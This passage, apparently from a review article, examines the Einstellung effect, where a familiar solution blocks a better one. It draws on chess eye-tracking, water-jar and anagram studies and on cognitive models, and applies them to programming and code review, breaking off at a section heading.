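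Sheridan and Reingold asked the players afterwards what they had been thinking. Two of the eight experts who chose the familiar move, and four of the eight club players, had not ruled out that it gave checkmate. These players had missed the flaw in the checkmate idea, but the move happened to be good anyway. In the other three problems the familiar move was a blunder, and every expert avoided it. The losing move in the 2008 experiment therefore seems to be an exception, perhaps because players found it harder to see why it lost.

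More recent studies address related questions without testing the effect directly. Scherbakova and colleagues had 132 players choose moves in three positions, and strong players rated the moves for qualities such as originality, sacrifice and correctness. Experts scored highest, but intermediate players scored lower than beginners. The researchers suggest that intermediate players may be the most constrained by what they have learned.

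That would fit a popular idea of how expertise develops, but the evidence is thin, with only eight rated beginners and twenty intermediate players. The scale also gives credit for moves that break the usual rules of good play, which beginners can make by accident. On the first problem, the beginners scored higher than the lower intermediate group for breaking rules (4.2 against 3.1 out of 5) but lower for correctness (2.4 against 3.4). On the other two problems, the beginners scored higher on both measures.

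Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, examined how far players can trust the first move that comes to mind. Their 92 players had 15 seconds to name a move, 45 seconds to list others and four minutes to make a final choice. The first move was not significantly better than the later ones, although move quality fell from the first to the third in an earlier study of stronger players by Medvegy and colleagues. Players in the 2026 study kept their first move as the final choice in only 37 per cent of cases. This shows that players often abandon a first idea when they have to write down others and have time to compare them, but not that listing alternatives overcomes the Einstellung effect, because most positions had several good moves.

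## Eye-tracking evidence on where solvers look

The chess players who settled for the smothered mate all said they had looked for a shorter solution. They may have been examining other moves or going over the same mate again without realising it. Thinking aloud can't show which, because people can report only what they notice about their own thinking. Researchers therefore recorded where players looked.

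### What an eye-tracker records

An eye-tracker films a person's eyes, usually in infrared light, and calculates which point on a screen they are looking at. When people look at a still picture, their eyes jump from one spot to another and pause briefly on each. Each pause is called a gaze fixation, which is different from fixation on an idea. Researchers add up how long a person's gaze rests in one region of the screen and count how often it returns.

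Sheridan and Reingold's eye tracker was precise enough to distinguish one chessboard square from another. It took 1,000 readings a second, with an error of less than half a degree of visual angle, and each square was about 3.4 degrees wide.

Gaze is most informative about a chess player's thinking when some squares matter to only one of two solutions. A player who claims to be searching for a new idea but keeps looking at squares that matter only to the old one is probably still thinking about the old one. *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving*, a study of matchstick puzzles, recommends eye-tracking particularly when people may not remember or report what they are attending to.

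The inference can fail because people can stare at a square while thinking of something else, or think about a square without looking at it. The second is a particular problem with strong chess players. Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001), in *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, found that experts take in a far larger area of the board at once than weaker players do, unless the pieces are arranged at random. An expert may therefore notice a piece without looking straight at it.

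### Searching on the same squares

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet's *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008) tracked the eyes of chess experts who were trying to find the shortest win. The experts were the candidate masters in the later experiment, and each saw only one version of the smothered-mate problem. According to Bilalić and McLeod's Scientific American article, five players saw the two-solution version.

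In a 2010 account of the study, Bilalić and colleagues list the squares they compared. Three represented the smothered mate: g5, where the white knight starts; g8, where White sacrifices the queen; and f7, where the knight gives mate. Four represented the shorter solution: h6, where the queen goes; g7 and h7, where it then threatens mate; and b2, which lies on the long diagonal that runs through g7 to the black king.

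The division is imperfect because the knight passes through h6 in the smothered mate and guards h7 from g5 in the shorter solution. These overlaps would distort the results in opposite directions, so they probably don't explain the findings.

The researchers analysed the first ten seconds and the last five separately, and split the time between into quarters. Players with the two-solution version kept looking at the smothered-mate squares throughout and spent little time on the squares for the three-move mate, even though they said they were searching for a shorter win. When the researchers later told them that the shorter mate had been there, one player refused to believe it, saying, "I would have noticed such a simple solution."

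According to the 2010 account, players with the one-solution version at first divided their time equally between the two sets of squares, but the Scientific American article says they began with the squares for the smothered mate. In both accounts, the players turned to the squares for the shorter mate before they announced it.

The smothered mate also slowed experts down after it had stopped working (78 seconds against 37). The 78 seconds probably come from the first chess experiment, not the eye-tracking study, because they match the average for the 23 experts who missed the short mate there. Scientific American also mentions 37 seconds, but as the average time players took to settle on the smothered mate, so one of the two accounts may contain an error.

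The eye-tracking result is good evidence that players misjudged their own search, but weaker evidence about how thoroughly they searched. Players needed time to find the smothered mate and check all five moves, and would naturally look at its squares while doing so. If they did take about 37 seconds, each quarter lasted less than six seconds, and only the later quarters provide much evidence about the search for an alternative. In the last five seconds, a player about to answer "smothered mate" had good reason to check it once more.

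The Scientific American article goes further and says that people influenced by the effect "literally do not see" details that could help them. Gaze data from five players can't establish this. The players still spent a little time looking at the squares for the shorter mate, and experts can see much of the board without looking directly at it.

### Players who found the better move

Nobody in the 2008 study found the shorter mate while the smothered mate was available, so the researchers could compare success and failure only across two different positions. Sheridan and Reingold could compare both outcomes on the same position, the first of their four problems. Eight experts and eight club players chose the good but familiar move there, and nine experts found a better one.

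In all four problems, the tempting checkmate was in one corner of the board and the best move was outside that corner. Eight other problems, mixed in with these four, disguised the purpose of the experiment.

Players started each problem with their eyes on the centre of the board. Experts looked at the corner after an average of 0.4 seconds and club players after 0.7. Most players said afterwards that they had considered the familiar move first. Over the four problems, both groups spent slightly more than 60 per cent of their time looking at the corner. This figure is hard to interpret by itself and less informative than the change over time, because there was no version of the problems without the tempting attack, and players would presumably have looked at a threatened king anyway.

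On the first problem, the experts who found a best move looked at the corner less and less. Neither the experts nor the club players who chose the familiar move showed this decline. Comparing the two groups of experts keeps the position and the general level of skill the same. The results also suggest that fixated experts were about as stuck as fixated club players, although groups of eight are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

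However, the successful experts visited the corner more often than the players who chose the familiar move, especially towards the end. Sheridan and Lahaye (2014) suggest in *Psychological warfare and Einstellung effect* that these experts had already ruled out checkmate and were working out how the better move would affect the pieces there. One expert, for example, explained that a knight was "missing in action" and that the best move would help bring it into the attack.

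Players may look at the familiar squares for a long time because they are stuck, or because they have found a better move and are checking its consequences. Sheridan and Reingold warn that looking time alone may exaggerate how stuck players are, and they recommend counting visits as well. Their warning also applies to the 2008 study, but less strongly, because the players with the two-solution version never found a better move to check.

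### Before the discovery

Comparing successful and unsuccessful players presents another difficulty. Someone who has found a better move will naturally look at it, so the shift of gaze may be a result of the discovery and not a cause. *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure* (Ninomiya, Terai and Miwa, 2022) makes this criticism of dividing the time spent on a chess problem into quarters, because nobody knows in which quarter the player had the new idea.

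They avoided the difficulty by tracking students' eyes during a long series of water-jar problems, where each answer shows which method the student used. Sixty students saw five jars in a row on a screen and learned to start with the middle jar and subtract both jars on its right. The students then received 50 two-solution problems, in which they could instead subtract just the jar on the far left. In one problem the jars held 65, 63, 79, 24 and 41, and the target was 14. The long method gives 79 − 24 − 41, and the short one gives 79 − 65.

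Of the 46 students in the main results, 31 eventually found the short method. The eye-movement analysis compared 21 of them with the 15 who never found it. The table shows the percentage of time each group spent looking at the left side of the screen, which only the short method requires.

| Problem | Students who found the short method | Students who never found it |
|---|---|---|
| First set problem | 14 | 16 |
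| Two problems before the discovery | 11 | 3 |
| One problem before the discovery | 12 | 3 |
| The problem where they first used the short method | 32 | 3 |

Students in the second group made no discovery, so Ninomiya and colleagues estimated their figures for the same stage of the series by fitting a straight line to each student's results.

The two groups started out alike but differed before anyone in the first group reported the short method. Surprisingly, the successful students were still looking at the left side about as much as at the start, rather than looking around more, while the others had almost stopped looking there. Ignoring those jars makes sense for someone who wants to finish quickly, since the long method doesn't need them, but it also removes the chance to notice that one of them would give the answer in a single step.

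Gaze is probably a better guide to attention here than in chess. A chess expert can recognise a piece from the corner of the eye, but most people have to look at or near a two-digit number to read it. Students who spent 3 per cent of their time on the left side can't have read those numbers often.

The study still doesn't prove that looking more widely causes discovery. Successful students may have been more curious or suspected that a shorter method existed, and either could have led them both to look at the left-hand jars and to find the method. Ninomiya and colleagues left out four students who admitted finding the short method before they reported it, but others may have partly worked it out without saying so. An experiment could test for causation by making some students look at the left-hand jars, for example by asking them to read every number aloud.

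### Stuck on a word without looking at it

Familiarity can also slow people down without holding their gaze. In the anagram study, Ellis and Reingold found that students took about two seconds longer when the three middle letters spelled a word. Yet the students' first and later looks at those letters were shorter when they spelled a word, whereas the smothered mate had held the chess players' gaze. The students spent longer on each visit to the surrounding single letters and went back and forth more often.

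Ellis and Reingold suggest that students could easily remember a word, so they didn't need to keep looking at it, but found it harder to break it up and fit new letters into it. They add that the word may have occupied students' minds in ways that eye movements can't reveal. This is an important limit on eye-tracking, because someone may look in all the right places and still be stuck.

However, the anagrams did not closely test the chess finding. The middle letters were always part of the answer, so Ellis and Reingold could not have told whether students were looking at the old word or at letters they needed for the new one.

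In the anagrams, one of the three outer letters was a decoy that did not belong in the answer. When students went on to solve a problem, they looked at the decoy as much as at the useful letters during the first half of their time on it. In the second half they looked at the decoy less, even when they said afterwards that the answer had come to them suddenly. They had apparently begun to rule it out before they were aware of making progress.

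### Familiar moves that lose

The studies so far concern people who missed a better solution. Sheridan and Reingold's other three problems come closer to testing whether people miss a flaw, because the familiar move was a blunder that lost pieces or badly weakened White's position. One problem resembled the smothered mate. White seemed able to sacrifice a rook on g8 and then mate with the knight on f7, but a black bishop guarded f7, so White would lose the rook for nothing.

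All the experts and most of the club players avoided the blunders. Both groups looked at the corner early and then gradually turned away from it. Sheridan and Lahaye show one expert's eye movements on the smothered-mate lookalike. The expert spent much of the time looking at the tempting corner, then began to look at the best move, on the other side of the board, and chose it. Most players reported considering the familiar move first on these problems too, so a person can think of a familiar bad idea first without accepting it.

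Sheridan and Reingold suggest that when the familiar solution is a blunder, players get feedback that it won't work, which gives them a reason to look for another. Nobody told the players that the moves were bad, so they had to work this out themselves by calculating a few moves ahead. Experts can do this fairly easily in such positions because all the pieces are in view, the rules are exact, and the loss comes soon after the mistake.

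The chess evidence that experts miss better solutions therefore does not show that they will miss flaws equally often. Experts may still be more likely to miss a flaw when the refutation is harder to find, as it perhaps was for the losing move in the earlier experiment.

Flaws in code vary in the same way. A programmer can quickly see that a function returns the wrong value for an obvious input. To find the flaw in the online-shop example, the reviewer has to imagine two copies of the program running at once, which the code doesn't show. We can learn something about the first kind of flaw from the blunder problems, but very little about the second.

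The comparison between good and bad familiar moves also has weaknesses. Only one problem had a good familiar move, so something particular to that position may explain why so many experts chose it. That problem also always came before the three blunder problems, so players had already seen one promising attack that didn't lead to mate and may have become more careful.

The first problem gives another reason for caution, because nothing went wrong on the board to alert the two experts who had not ruled out checkmate. A code reviewer may be in a similar position when a flawed change works in every case the tests cover.

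## Theories of why a familiar solution blocks others

Gaze records show that people keep looking at the parts of a problem that matter to the familiar solution, but not why. Psychologists have developed three theories to explain this. The familiar solution may steer people's attention, people may prefer it because it has worked before, or they may have decided, more or less sensibly, that further thought isn't worth the effort. All three could be true at once, but they suggest different remedies.

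### A pattern that directs attention

Bilalić and colleagues explain the chess results as a feedback loop. Recognising a familiar kind of position activates a schema, which is stored knowledge of that kind of situation and how to deal with it. The schema directs the player's attention to the features relevant to it, so the player notices fewer of the others. What the player notices then seems to confirm the schema, which makes alternatives even less likely to come to mind. The player overlooks or dismisses details that don't fit, while believing that the search is open-minded.

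This explains why players who said they were looking for a shorter mate kept looking at the old one, but not why the strongest players escaped the effect more often. To explain that, Bilalić and colleagues draw on chunking theory, which William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973. According to this theory, experts learn to see groups of pieces as single units, or chunks. A king, a rook and three pawns in their usual places after castling might form one chunk. Recognizing a chunk can also bring suitable actions to mind. As players gain experience, they divide their chunks more finely, so two positions that look alike to a weaker player can suggest different moves to a stronger one.

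Fernand Gobet and Simon's 1996 template theory adds that some chunks grow into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. The slots let an expert quickly register that a bishop stands on an unusual square. Templates also let players search in terms of plans and types of position instead of single moves. On this theory, the more expertise people have, the harder it should be to fixate them on a familiar solution.

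Programmers may store patterns in a similar way. One programmer's template for "check whether the order exists, then save it" might include a slot for whether two copies of the program can run at once. That programmer would probably ask about this in the online-shop example, while one who had used the pattern just as often, but only in simple programs, might not.

### One mechanism for many biases?

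Bilalić and colleagues propose that the same loop causes many other biases in reasoning, perception and memory. For example, people accept weaker evidence for their own views than for opposing ones. People shown the names of some American states recall fewer names in total than people shown none. In a 1949 experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, people needed a much longer look to describe a playing card correctly if its colour was wrong. Even after a full second, they mistook many of these cards for normal ones, for example taking a black three of hearts for a red one.

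Of these, the card experiment most resembles missing a flaw, because the error was in plain view and people reported what is usually there. But code reviewers have much longer than a second and can look again.

Bilalić and colleagues leave it to future work to establish the common mechanism, and they suggest recording eye movements during the water-jar task. Ninomiya and colleagues later did this and found that the students who never found the short method had almost stopped looking at the jars it required. This supports using the loop to explain the water-jar results too.

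Other cases fit less well. In the anagram study, a familiar word slowed students down without holding their gaze. Someone trying to recall the names of states has nothing to look at, so "attention" must mean something different there. People have to read unwelcome evidence before they can hold it to a higher standard, so that bias must lie partly in how they judge the evidence. An early idea distorts later thinking in all these cases, but it could do so in several ways. The common mechanism is a reasonable conjecture, but studies of confirmation bias or memory are weak evidence about how people review code.

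### A method that has paid off

The second theory comes from ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, count about 1,000 scientific publications on it. ACT-R represents skills as rules such as "if you see a light, press the button". Each rule has a utility, a number based on the rewards that followed when the model used it. If several rules fit the situation, the model adds random noise to each utility and uses the rule with the highest total.

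*Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (Sergeyuk, Titov and colleagues, 2023) describes how Marsha Lovett and John Anderson applied this idea to mental set in 1996. In Lovett and Anderson's account, the chance that a person picks a solution depends on how often it has succeeded and how close it seems to bring them to the goal. Their earlier paper, *Making Heads or Tails out of Selecting Problem-Solving Strategies* (1995), examined how people choose between methods.

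The current version of ACT-R uses a later formula, which Gall and Frühwirth (2014), in *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R*, set out:

U ← U + a(R − U)

Here U is the utility of a method, R is the reward it has just received, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Each reward moves U part of the way towards R. The model reduces each reward by the time since it used the rule, so a slow method receives less than a quick one.

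A formula called softmax gives the approximate chance of choosing method A over method B:

P(A) = exp(U_A/t) / [exp(U_A/t) + exp(U_B/t)]

The "temperature" t represents the amount of noise. At a low temperature the method with the higher utility is nearly always selected, and at a high temperature the choice is closer to random.

The numbers in the next table are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. They assume a learning rate of 0.2, a reward of 10 for each success, a temperature of 2, and two methods that both start at 0. Only one method gets any practice.

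| Successes | Utility of the practised method | Chance of choosing it over the untried one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 73 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 97 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 99 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 99 |

The first success makes the most difference, as it did in Crooks and McNeil's study, where students mostly gave up the short method after a single set problem. If the practised method fails after five successes and brings no reward, its utility drops from 6.7 to 5.4, and the model still picks it 94 per cent of the time. Five failures in a row would lower this to 75 per cent. Under this formula, a person can see a method fail and still think of it first on the next attempt.

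It explains less easily why many students got stuck on the one-solution problem only after forty set problems, since the utilities in the table barely differ between ten and forty. An older ACT-R rule may do better. According to Gall and Frühwirth, it set utility at PG − C, where P is the method's share of successes, G is the value of the goal (usually 20 seconds) and C is the average time the method takes. The count of successes starts at one, so after three failures a method with ten earlier successes would have a P of 79 per cent, and one with forty would have 93 per cent. Failures would therefore lower P less for a method with long practice. How soon the solver switches would still depend on the utility that the modeller gives the untried method.

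Under both rules, a person chooses only between methods they already have in mind. A solver who has never thought of 23 − 3 has not assigned it a utility, so the theory is better at explaining why people prefer an old method than why they fail to think of a new one.

Repetition might also matter without any reward. In Gordon Logan's instance theory, which Bilalić and colleagues review, each encounter with a problem leaves a memory of its solution. People use whichever comes first, a remembered solution or the result of a slower general procedure, and recall gets faster as memories accumulate. But Lewin's experiments suggest that repetition alone isn't always enough.

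### When thinking is expensive

Herbert Simon argued that in complicated situations people usually look for a solution that is good enough, because the best one may be out of reach. More recent work expresses this as a trade-off. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people plan with a simplified picture of a task and that its value is

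V(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

In this formula, c is the set of details in the picture, and π_c is the plan a person makes using those details. U(π_c) is how well the plan works in the real situation, and C(c) is the mental effort, measured here as the number of details. Someone who plans to move a coffee table using a picture that doesn't include the couch has less to think about, but may trip over the couch.

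In one test, 161 people navigated 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Their ratings broadly matched the formula's predictions. In another experiment, people also remembered obstacles that mattered to choosing a route but lay far from the path they took. Control groups looked at the same mazes without planning, or followed a marked trail, and their memories could not fully explain the result.

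This account explains why people ignore useless details, but not why they keep ignoring them once they become useful. *Rational simplification and rigidity in human planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023) therefore adds a second penalty, for switching from one kind of picture to another. Mark Ho gives an everyday example in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Pedestrians usually treat a building as one solid obstacle, although it contains hallways they might walk through. This habit is sensible, but it could hide a shortcut.

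The experiment used mazes made of blocks with small notches. Ho's lecture *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial* describes 12 training mazes followed by 8 test mazes. People who had learned to ignore the notches tended to keep ignoring them when a notch offered a better route. In two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, a model with both costs explained people's good and bad choices and their reaction times.

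Whether this rigidity is rational depends on how far ahead a person looks. Suppose, for illustration, that using a notch saves 5 units of effort, thinking about notches takes 2, and someone used to seeing only blocks must spend another 4, once, to switch. A newcomer who uses the notch gains 3, but the person used to blocks would lose 1 on a single maze and should carry on as before. If eight mazes in a row have such a notch, however, switching gains 20 overall (8 × 3 − 4). A person who still ignores the notches must have underestimated how useful they would be, or must find switching much harder than in this example.

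Knowing what to ignore is also difficult. Ho, Abel and colleagues calculated the best simplification by trying every possible subset of obstacles, 128 for a maze with seven, but they don't suggest that people do this. People with limited minds need an easier way to guess which details matter, and the guess can be wrong. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues similarly found, in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022), that people's planning was broadly close to the best trade-off but departed from it systematically. According to *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, people's attention to an object in a maze also depends on how close it is to other objects. Some of the simplification may therefore come from ordinary limits on attention, in which case the economy and attention theories partly describe the same process.

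### Where the theories disagree

The next table lists what each theory would predict. Some of these predictions are inferences, because the theories were not all designed to answer the same questions.

| Change | Attention | Learned success | Economy of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method visibly fails | Helps, but attention may return to it | Helps gradually, perhaps more slowly after long practice | Helps quickly unless switching is costly |
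| Higher stakes | Little help | May favour the method with the best record | People search more |
| More time | Little help if they search in the same place | Some help, through chance | Helps if further search seems worthwhile |
| General warning | Little help | Little help | Helps if it implies that a better answer exists |

The learned-success column's prediction about stakes comes from the older rule, PG − C. Higher stakes increase G, which gives more weight to a method's record of success and less to the time it takes. The economy theory predicts the opposite, because a more valuable result justifies a longer search.

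The water-jar results on stakes and effort favour the economy explanation. People found more short solutions when vaccine was scarce or when they had to pour real water. But scarcity also made the long solution less adequate, so learned success could explain some of the improvement under scarcity. Learned success more easily explains why rats took a long path to food when a short one was open, unless switching paths took them considerable effort.

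Chess players had no time limit in the first experiment but typically spent only a few seconds looking for a better solution, as the economy theory would suggest. But their eyes stayed on the squares of the familiar solution even during that search, which supports the attention theory. The after-effect also counts against an explanation based purely on saving effort, since the smothered mate slowed players down on a position where it no longer worked and thinking about it could save them no effort.

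Economy could also explain why some warnings worked better than others. "Don't be blind" suggests that there is something to see, which gives people much more reason to search than a definition of the Einstellung effect does. Sergeyuk and colleagues tried to weaken the influence of programmers' past success by telling them to forget earlier tasks and solutions. They also changed the colours of the code editor, but this was not enough to make the programmers switch methods. An instruction to forget may be too weak to undo the effect of years of success.

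Economy of effort best explains why people accept a longer answer that works, since making the shorter answer more worthwhile changes what they do. It is a less convincing explanation of why people stay stuck after their method has failed. Attention and past success with the method seem more important in those cases.

### When someone else supplies the solution

None of these theories was developed for people who check work by another person or an agent, so the following is inference.

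The attention theory implies that someone checking a solution should find it especially hard to think of a better one. The chess players could at least see the squares needed for the shorter mate, whereas a reviewer of the online-shop change sees the lines that look for an existing order but nothing that points to a database rule. The experiment with American states suggests that seeing other people's examples can also make it harder to come up with one's own ideas. A flaw is different because it may be in the lines the reviewer is reading, just as the wrong colour was on the card. If the flaw is something missing from the code, the reviewer again has to recall it from memory.

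If learned success explains the effect, code reviewers may come to favor the rule "if the code looks familiar, approve it", because they don't carry out the method themselves. Passing tests and a quick approval would reward that rule. In Gall and Frühwirth's version of ACT-R, a reward goes to the rules used since the last reward, so a bug that appeared months later would not reduce the value of the rule that let it through. Programmers can trace a bug back to a review, but only if someone investigates and tells them.

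Fixation may not require first-hand experience. In *Functional fixedness in chimpanzees*, chimpanzees that had learned a tool's function by watching another chimpanzee were also slower to use it for something new. This is some evidence that watching a solution can cause fixation, as practising it can, though the study concerned tool use and not checking someone else's work.

The economy theory implies that a ready-made solution makes it more attractive to stop searching, because accepting it takes almost no effort, while devising an alternative takes as much as before. The same reasoning applies to checking for flaws. Suppose a careful check of a code change takes 20 minutes and finds half of all serious flaws, and each one missed leads to 40 hours of extra work. If one change in fifty has such a flaw, the check saves 24 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. If only one in a hundred does,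 it saves 12 minutes, which is less than the check takes. Skipping the check is then reasonable, even though the reviewer will sometimes miss a flaw, provided the estimate of one in a hundred is right. Familiar-looking code could lead the reviewer to underestimate the rate.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations by paying some reviewers a substantial bonus for each flaw they find in conventional and odd-looking code. If reviewers miss flaws in conventional code because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort, the bonus should remove most of the difference in how many flaws they miss in the two kinds of code. If the familiar pattern directs their attention away from flaws, reviewers offered the bonus would spend longer on the conventional code but still miss more of its flaws.

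## Experiments on writing, reading and debugging code

A programmer can get stuck on a familiar solution while writing code, misread a program by assuming it does what programs usually do, or keep a wrong idea about the cause of a bug. Researchers have studied all three, mostly with short programs and often with students. The experiments on reading and debugging are closer to code review than those on writing, because they concern missed flaws rather than missed better solutions.

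### Students who repeat an approach

In *Incidence of Einstellung Effect among Programming Students and its Relationship with Achievement*, Obispo, Castro and Rodrigo (2018) gave 73 computing students at two universities in the Philippines three problems and 40 minutes for each. In the "Rainfall" problem, the program has to read numbers until the user enters −999, then print the average of the non-negative ones. In the "TF" problem, it reads a series of letters and prints T if they were all T, F if exactly one was F, and X otherwise. In the "Adding Machine" problem, it reads groups of numbers separated by zeros and prints the sum of each group.

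One common way to solve all three is to use a single loop (a block of instructions that the program repeats) that processes each entry as soon as the user types it. Another is to read in all the entries before processing them. Obispo and colleagues counted a full Einstellung effect if a student used the same approach in all three programs, and a partial effect if in two.

| Score on a programming test beforehand | Students | Full effect | Partial effect | None |
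|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40 | 9 | 8 | 23 |
| Higher | 33 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| All | 73 | 24 (33%) | 18 (25%) | 31 (42%) |

The better students appear to have been more fixated, with 45 per cent showing the full effect against 23 per cent of the others, but the scoring probably explains much of the difference. The researchers put programs with too many errors in a separate category and never counted two of them as the same approach. A student who failed all three problems therefore counted as showing no effect, and most of the 31 students in the last column had made serious errors.

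The same difficulty affects another result. Students who repeated an approach did better on the last problem, and Obispo and colleagues conclude that the Einstellung effect helped them. But a program could count as a repeat only if it was good enough to classify, so repetition would have been associated with better programs even if the effect had not helped.

A more basic problem is also that the study measured repetition, not whether anyone missed a better solution. Luchins's long method was clearly worse than the short one, but a single loop is a reasonable way to solve all three problems. Among students who began with Rainfall, 20 used one approach throughout, and five of them wrote a working program for the last problem. Five others changed approach for the last problem, and one of them succeeded. These numbers are very small, but they show no sign that repetition did harm.

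The order of the problems provides better evidence of a habit. Of the 40 students who solved Rainfall, TF and then the Adding Machine, 20 showed the full effect. Of the 33 who started with the Adding Machine, only four did. Rainfall and TF look different but need almost the same structure, so a student who had succeeded with one might well carry the approach to the other, as people do in a run of similar jar problems. However, nobody who started with the Adding Machine solved it. Many of those first attempts may have fallen into the error category, which would have ruled out a full effect.

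Some students also watched a short video that presented both approaches to Rainfall. They repeated themselves somewhat more than the others did. The paper describes this difference as significant, but the reported p-value is 0.29, so it could easily be due to chance. The results show no sign that the video weakened the habit.

### Python habits

The tasks that Sergeyuk and colleagues gave to Python developers were closer to two-solution problems, because a published style guide prefers one answer to the other. For example, here are two ways to add up a list of numbers:

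```
total = 0
for n in numbers:
    total += n
```

```
total = sum(numbers)
```

Both give the same total, but the second uses a built-in Python function and is shorter and faster. The other three tasks were to number the items in a list, check the type of a variable's value, and go through a text letter by letter. Sergeyuk and colleagues deliberately chose tasks about style and speed instead of bugs. A program with poor style still runs, so nothing forces its author to give up the habit. The study can therefore show whether people miss a better solution, but not whether they miss bugs.

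The researchers first had 129 developers write a short program that needed all four operations, then tick the functions they knew on a list. Fifty-seven developers (44 per cent) used at least one inferior idiom (a customary way of writing a small step) although they had ticked the better one. The most common was the inferior check on a variable's type, which 26 people used. Fourteen added up numbers with a loop although they knew `sum`.

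The checklist is a sensible way to exclude people who didn't know the better idiom, but it provides weaker evidence than the chess experiments. The chess experts found the shorter mate themselves in the one-solution version, whereas someone who recognises the name of a function might never think to use it.

A week or more later, 39 of the 57 completed the main experiment. They solved four tasks, then four more with the same structure but different wording, and were told to write the most efficient code they could. Between the two sets, the editor's colours switched from light to dark or the reverse for one group. A second group got the same switch and a message that the first tasks had only been a warm-up, which they should forget. A third group continued with neither the switch nor the message.

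Only two people switched from an inferior idiom to a better one, and both were among the ten or so who had simply carried on. None of the 29 people given new colours switched, and they rated the colour change about 1 out of 5 for helpfulness.

Sergeyuk and colleagues took the idea from experiments by Tukhtieva, who placed bright photographs behind pictures of water jars and found that this weakened the mental set. Sergeyuk's team made the new colours in the editor much milder because they wanted something people could use at work. Their result therefore counts against mild colour changes more than against drastic ones.

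It is also unclear whether all these developers were fixated. One said that other ideas had come to mind, but that it was difficult to use a different solution in such simple tasks. Another replaced a loop with a shorter expression, then said the new code would be harder to understand when debugging. Some people may keep their loops because they prefer them, or because the improvement is too small to be worth considering.

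Developers who habitually used an inferior idiom averaged 25 months of Python experience, compared with 37 months for the rest. The method may understate this gap because it counted people who used a loop without having heard of `sum` as free of the habit, and they were presumably beginners. So experience seems to help. But a developer who has typed `sum` for years may also be using it out of habit, and would then be no more flexible than the others, having only happened to learn a better idiom.

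### A missing line

Someone reading code, unlike someone writing it, doesn't choose the solution. Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), proposed that expert programmers rely on knowledge of "plans", which are stock fragments for routine jobs such as keeping a running total, and "rules of discourse", which are conventions for combining plans into a program. One such rule is that a variable's name should reflect what it does. In the terms of schema theory, a plan is a schema for a piece of code.

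In *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), from the same group, tested what happens when a program departs from a plan. They gave students with at least two semesters of programming one of two versions of a program with a line missing. The students had to write the line that would most reasonably complete it, without being told what the program was for.

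Both versions calculate the average of the numbers a user types in, and the user types 99999 to stop. The conventional version leaves the 99999 out of the calculation. Its total and count both start at 0, and the missing line sets the starting count. The unconventional version includes the 99999 in both the total and the count. To make up for this, it starts the total at −99999, so the count has to start at −1.

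Suppose the user types 10, 20 and 99999. In the unconventional version, the total is −99999 + 10 + 20 + 99999 = 30. The count starts at −1 and rises by one for each of the three numbers, so it ends at 2 and the program reports the correct average, 15. If a reader fills in the usual 0 as the starting count, the program will divide 30 by 3 and report 10.

Of the 47 students with the conventional version, 37 filled in the correct line, compared with only three of the 44 with the unconventional version. Those three took about 4 minutes on average, while the 41 who got it wrong took 2.4, hardly longer than the 2.3 minutes students needed to complete the conventional version correctly. Most of the 41 apparently did not notice anything that needed extra thought.

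The 1984 study offers evidence that expectation affected the results, though the unconventional version might also be harder because working out the −1 takes some arithmetic. According to Détienne's 1990 book chapter, *Expert Programming Knowledge*, experts did better than novices overall, but unconventional programs lowered the experts' performance more. The experts also tended to write the conventional line where it was wrong. If the programs had only been difficult, the experts' wrong answers should have been more varied.

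On this evidence, reviewers should prefer conventional code, because the students understood the conventional program far better. They had trouble with a program that followed a familiar pattern almost everywhere but broke it in one place. Conventional code with a bug may look just like that program.

Détienne describes a study by Widowski and Eyferth in which experts read usual programs from the top down, guided by what they expected to find, and worked more from the details in unusual ones. Reading from the top down would make conventional code quicker to read, but small departures from convention easier to miss.

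### Misleading beacons

Readers can recognise a plan from only part of it. Psychologists of programming use the word "beacon" for a visible feature that typically indicates a particular operation. Lines that swap two neighbouring items in a list, for example, suggest that the program is sorting the list. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) reports research that found at least two types of beacon: single lines that hint at what the code does, and more complex ones that reveal the main goals of the program. Experts, but not novices, seemed to rely on beacons.

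A beacon can mislead readers. For example, a programmer might copy the swapping lines into a program that shuffles a list, or change what a function called `sort` does without renaming it. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), a literature review, notes that readers don't necessarily check the assumptions they base on such cues, and that misleading cues have led people to misunderstand code. If experts use beacons more, a misplaced one should mislead them more, unless they are also better at noticing that the surrounding code doesn't fit.

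Misleading names don't always have a large effect. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked people to predict the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. They made some functions harder to follow by replacing the names, sometimes with deliberately misleading ones, or by rearranging the order in which the steps run. People generally took longer over these and tended to make more mistakes. Heavier obfuscation made the task harder in JavaScript, but in Python people did about as well with some of the renamed versions as with the original, and occasionally better.

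The task may be part of the reason. Someone who has to predict an exact output must trace the values through the code line by line, and can do so without relying on the names. A reviewer who only wants to know roughly what a function does has more reason to trust its name.

### Predicting what a program will print

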